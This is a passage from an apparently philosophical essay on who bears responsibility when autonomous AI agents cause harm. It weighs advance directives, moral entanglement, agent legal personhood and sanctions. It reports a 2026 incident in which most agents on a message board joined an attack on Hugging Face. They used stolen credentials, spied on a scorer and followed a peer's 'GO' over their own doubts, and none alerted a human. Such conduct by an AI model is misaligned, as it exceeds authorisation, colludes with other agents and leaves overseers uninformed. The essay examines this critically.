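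*Meaningful human command* also proposes an alternative to a blank check, the advance control directive. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write down how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. A commander would set out beforehand what a weapon may do and in which circumstances. The hosting company's directive might say that the agent may disable a server with medical records only if blocking its connections has failed and no analyst has answered within two minutes. Whoever approves that rule controls and understands it, so it is fair to blame them in the ordinary way if the rule is bad. But the directive covers only what its author thought of, so the responsibility gap remains if the agent misreads a label in a way nobody imagined.

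### Moral entanglement

Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even though they may not be to blame for the harm those systems cause. This responsibility comes from what Goetze calls moral entanglement, not from anyone's signature. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), which applies the idea to machine learning research, quotes Goetze's description of a relation in which it is uncertain "where one's own agency ends and where another's begins".

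The usual model is a parent with a small child. Suppose a toddler in a café pulls a stranger's laptop off a table, even though his mother is watching him as closely as anyone could. She isn't to blame, but she would be behaving badly if she shrugged and pointed out that she never touched the laptop. She ought to apologise, offer to pay and teach the boy not to do it again. Entanglement comes in degrees, and is stronger the more central the tie is to a person's identity. *From Model Performance to Claim* contrasts the strong tie between parent and child with the weaker one between citizens and a state that has committed wrongs.

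On this account, the people who built the clinic's agent would owe the patient an explanation of why it misread the label, and they would owe the hosting company's other customers a repair. They would not deserve blame for her injury, but they could deserve blame if they then refused to investigate or left the fault in place. This account has a clear advantage over the blank check because a company can't avoid these duties by declining to sign a form.

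The appeal to identity is harder to defend. It seems to imply that an engineer who takes pride in the agent owes more than a colleague who only wants the salary, which would reward indifference. Goetze could reply that the role matters more than the feeling, since a mother who cares little about her son still has to apologise for him. *From Model Performance to Claim* also relies on roles when it argues that scientists are accountable for publishing claims that nobody can reproduce. But deployers have roles too. The hosting company is like a nursery that has charge of the child for the day, and it chose what the agent could access.

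Sparrow used the comparison with parents to reach the opposite conclusion, that programmers eventually stop being responsible for a machine that has learned for itself. The right comparison depends on how much the developer still shapes the agent. A company that runs the model on its own computers and retrains it every few months is closer to the parent of a toddler, while one that published the model two years ago and can't change the copies is closer to the parent of an adult.

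The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a more demanding view. As *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes it, everyone whose actions helped cause a harm is fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended, though exceptions can be justified. The paper tests this view on the case of a company that builds good safeguards into a hacking agent. A customer later replaces the underlying model with a stronger one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The paper concludes that blaming the company would mean backdating its responsibility to a time when it lacked the necessary knowledge. The company may still have some responsibility because of its role. Entanglement would give the victims roughly the same result, since they could expect the company to warn its other customers and fix the product.

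Kiener (2025) arrives at a similar duty without the comparison to parents, using a theory of strict moral answerability that builds on the case of the blameless lorry driver. These accounts have different starting points, but under all of them the patient can have somebody to talk to and a careful person is not culpable.

### What an agent would need to be responsible

If no human deserves the blame, the agent is the remaining candidate. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* gives two traditional conditions for moral responsibility, which are that the agent acts freely, without coercion, and that it understands its own intentions and the consequences of its actions. *Meaningful human command* adds the ability to act on one's intentions when it matters, and reports that several philosophers would limit moral responsibility to humans and possibly sentient machines. Sparrow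 thought it made no sense to punish something that couldn't suffer, while Erskine objected that machines cannot yet reflect on their reasons.

It is hard to assess whether a machine is free from coercion, and harder to assess whether it is sentient. But observers can at least partly tell whether an agent changes what it does because of a moral reason. The attack on Hugging Face left a large record of agents writing about right and wrong while they decided what to do.

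Some of the agents withdrew. One read on the message board that others were taking over Hugging Face's servers and wrote that this was "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI also describes agents that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Another agent proposed on the board that it email a dataset's owner from a hijacked system to ask for access. It dropped the idea when an agent called 38148c objected that this was social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get access.

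The same record shows many agents that had doubts but continued. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, and that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

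No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human. A search found only three to six that considered it, and one decided against reporting exposed passwords because that wasn't its task. These counts are rough because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the incident.

### Moral reasons or imitation

Acting despite doubts doesn't rule out moral agency. People often do it, especially when a deadline is close and everyone around them is doing the same, and we usually blame them more if they knew it was wrong. An agent that really understood why the attack was wrong and joined anyway would seem more culpable than one that never thought about it.

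It is much less clear that the agents understood. They learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people often call hacking unethical and often make excuses for it, so an agent that does either could be continuing a familiar kind of text. But children also learn moral talk by imitation, so learning this way doesn't by itself settle whether the agents understood. Language models may also invent a reason for an act after performing it, as *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns. In the OpenAI record, the doubts often came before the act, which makes them better evidence than reasons given afterward, but doesn't prove that a doubt caused an agent to stop.

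Most of the agents were also copies of a single model. If one employee refuses to join a fraud and another agrees, we attribute the difference to their characters. Two copies have the same training, so any difference in their behavior must come from what each had read and from chance in how a model chooses its words. It is hard to see what either copy deserves credit or blame for.

Researchers can test whether an agent is sensitive to moral reasons by replaying its decision many times and changing one reason at a time. An agent that is sensitive to harm should become more reluctant as the harm gets worse, however the request is worded. One that only imitates this sensitivity might refuse an act described as "unauthorised" but agree to the same act when it is called "diagnostics". Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, even from its own researchers.

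The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7's attack on a real company. The model responded to prohibitions but took little account of the company's interests without one. Mythos 5 was even less responsive, because stronger signs that its target might be real changed its writing far more than its actions.

Agent 38148c, which objected to the email, shows how uneven this sensitivity can be. It objected to deceiving one researcher after it had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials, worked out how to make the company's servers reveal their files, and helped hundreds of agents rob the company. People can be inconsistent in this way too, but the record as a whole is evidence of only a patchy responsiveness to moral reasons. That responsiveness is useful to a developer, who can try to strengthen it, but it is too limited to justify blaming the agent instead of the people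 who ran it.

### Personhood as a bundle of duties

Courts could make an agent bear consequences without first deciding whether it understands anything. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers because it is useful. A society can confer some of these without the others. It might let an agent sign contracts, or make it subject to sanctions, without giving it a vote or deciding that it is conscious.

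The main precedent for assigning responsibility to the agent is the law of the sea. A court can arrest a ship and hear a case against the ship itself, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. If nobody defends the ship, the court can sell it and pay the victims. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 for a different reason, to recognise it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Unlike a ship, which has duties that others can enforce, the river mainly has claims on the people around it.

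Leibo and colleagues propose treating an agent that has no owner much as maritime law treats a ship. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies and then harms somebody. A court might seize its money or order its software "arrested". For this to work, the agent needs an address, meaning a stable identity through which others can find it, communicate with it and sanction it. A public register or a cryptographic key could provide one.

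The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a version of this problem on their own message board. On 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day. An agent can therefore have a verifiable name, but the most important organisers of the attack had all stopped running by early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents shut down together. Unlike a creditor, who can find a ship in a harbour, a court looking for these agents would have found only their records.

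Leibo and colleagues restrict their proposal to persistent agents, which remember past dealings and keep working for a long time. The proposal seems a sensible way to get victims paid when an ownerless agent has money in its account, though none of the agents in the 2026 incidents was ownerless. It makes the agent liable without showing that the agent deserves blame.

### What sanctions would achieve

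A sanction can compensate a victim, deter others or prevent a repetition. Compensation requires money. Suppose the agent in the payroll case were a legal person with $10,000 in its account and had caused the bookkeeper $200,000 of damage. If it were the only defendant, she would recover a twentieth of her loss.

Deterrence depends on whether the agent cares about what it stands to lose. Some agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One reasoned that its prospects were already close to nothing and concluded "Sacrifice rational." A threat to shut it down would probably have had little effect. Other agents protected their scores. One removed a device it had set up to spy on the scorer, because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. A penalty on the score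 might have deterred that agent, but the developer could impose that penalty through the design of the test, without a court.

Withdrawing a model can prevent a repetition, and OpenAI did so in July. It would be a poor punishment, because it also removes the copies that refused to take part. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader worried that such harsh treatment would set a bad example for future AI systems. Another wanted the name of an agent that had pulled out, so that people could honour it. A commenter suggested training models on the report with and without the name and comparing their behaviour. That is a good experiment for measuring how praise affects later models, but it would not show whether the agent had earned the praise.

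The strongest objection to making agents responsible is that companies could use them to avoid liability. Maritime law personified ships to reach owners who were hiding behind other companies. Seizing a ship puts pressure on its owner because the ship is valuable, but a company that abandons an agent can start an identical copy the same day. If courts allowed it, a firm could give each agent its own legal identity and almost no money, then direct every victim to seek compensation from the agent.

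A legislature could guard against this by requiring each agent to carry insurance and leaving the owner's liability unchanged. California already bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But with those safeguards, making the agent a legal person adds nothing for a victim who can find the owner.

### Gaps that may be worth having

Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) questions whether every gap needs filling. Danaher starts from the idea that some moral choices are tragic because duties conflict and no option satisfies them all. People cope in several ways, each with a drawback. They can persuade themselves that the choice was easy, which is a delusion. They can make the choice and live with it, which may haunt them. Or they can hand it to somebody else, who then carries the burden.

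A machine could take such a decision without suffering for it. Danaher argues that people gain this relief only if they accept that nobody is responsible for what the machine decides. If an inquiry later looks for the person who should have chosen differently, the burden returns.

Some security decisions could qualify. Suppose criminals have hijacked the server that controls one hospital's drug supplies and are using it to shut down another hospital's intensive care systems. Blocking the server's connections has failed, and someone has a minute to decide whether to disable it, which would endanger patients in the first hospital, or leave it on, which would endanger patients in the second. An analyst who made that choice carefully could still be troubled by it for years, and sparing her that is a real benefit.

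A choice is tragic only if every available option seriously wrongs somebody. Without that condition, any firm could describe an easy decision as a tragic one. Most of the decisions in the 2026 incidents did not meet it. OpenAI could have kept its tests switched off for another week, and Anthropic had no duty to connect its agent to a police form. In the original clinic case, the agent could have taken a milder measure. A company also shouldn't be able to use the argument if it created the dilemma by neglecting to prepare.

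Even in the case of the two hospitals, someone still has to decide that an agent may choose between the patients, and perhaps tell it what to prioritize. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* similarly argues that a military commander is not innocent if they reject an AI system that would have spared civilians and rely on a slower or less discriminating human process. Every available option leads to some harm for which the commander is morally responsible. If that is right, the commander who does use the system has also made a tragic choice. Danaher could answer that the burden is lighter for someone who sets a policy months ahead than for someone who picks between two patients in a minute. That is plausible, and the person who sets the policy also has time to ask others for advice.

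The relief also goes to the wrong person, at least from the patient's point of view. The analyst feels relieved, but the patient's family has nobody to hold responsible. Danaher's earlier work on retribution suggests that they will look for someone anyway. They would accept a gap more easily if it concerned only blame and the hospital's supplier still had to explain the decision and pay for their loss.

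Lawyers have had a similar argument about mistakes in war. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, compares an autonomous weapon that hits the wrong target with a soldier who does so by mistake. The law treats the soldier's mistake as an accident, not a crime. Heller argues that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is wider than the existing gap for human soldiers. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that the existing gap is even wider than Heller describes, but that this is no reason to accept it as inevitable. It also casts doubt on whether anyone can cleanly compare the two gaps.

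Danaher's position is bolder than Heller's because it treats some responsibility gaps as good, not merely tolerable. The reply to Heller also counts against it, since people who call a gap good have little reason to narrow it. A hosting company that wanted to rely on Danaher's argument could be asked to write down in advance which decisions it leaves to the agent and why no milder measure would be enough. The company would then have to answer for that list, even if nobody was to blame for what the agent chose.
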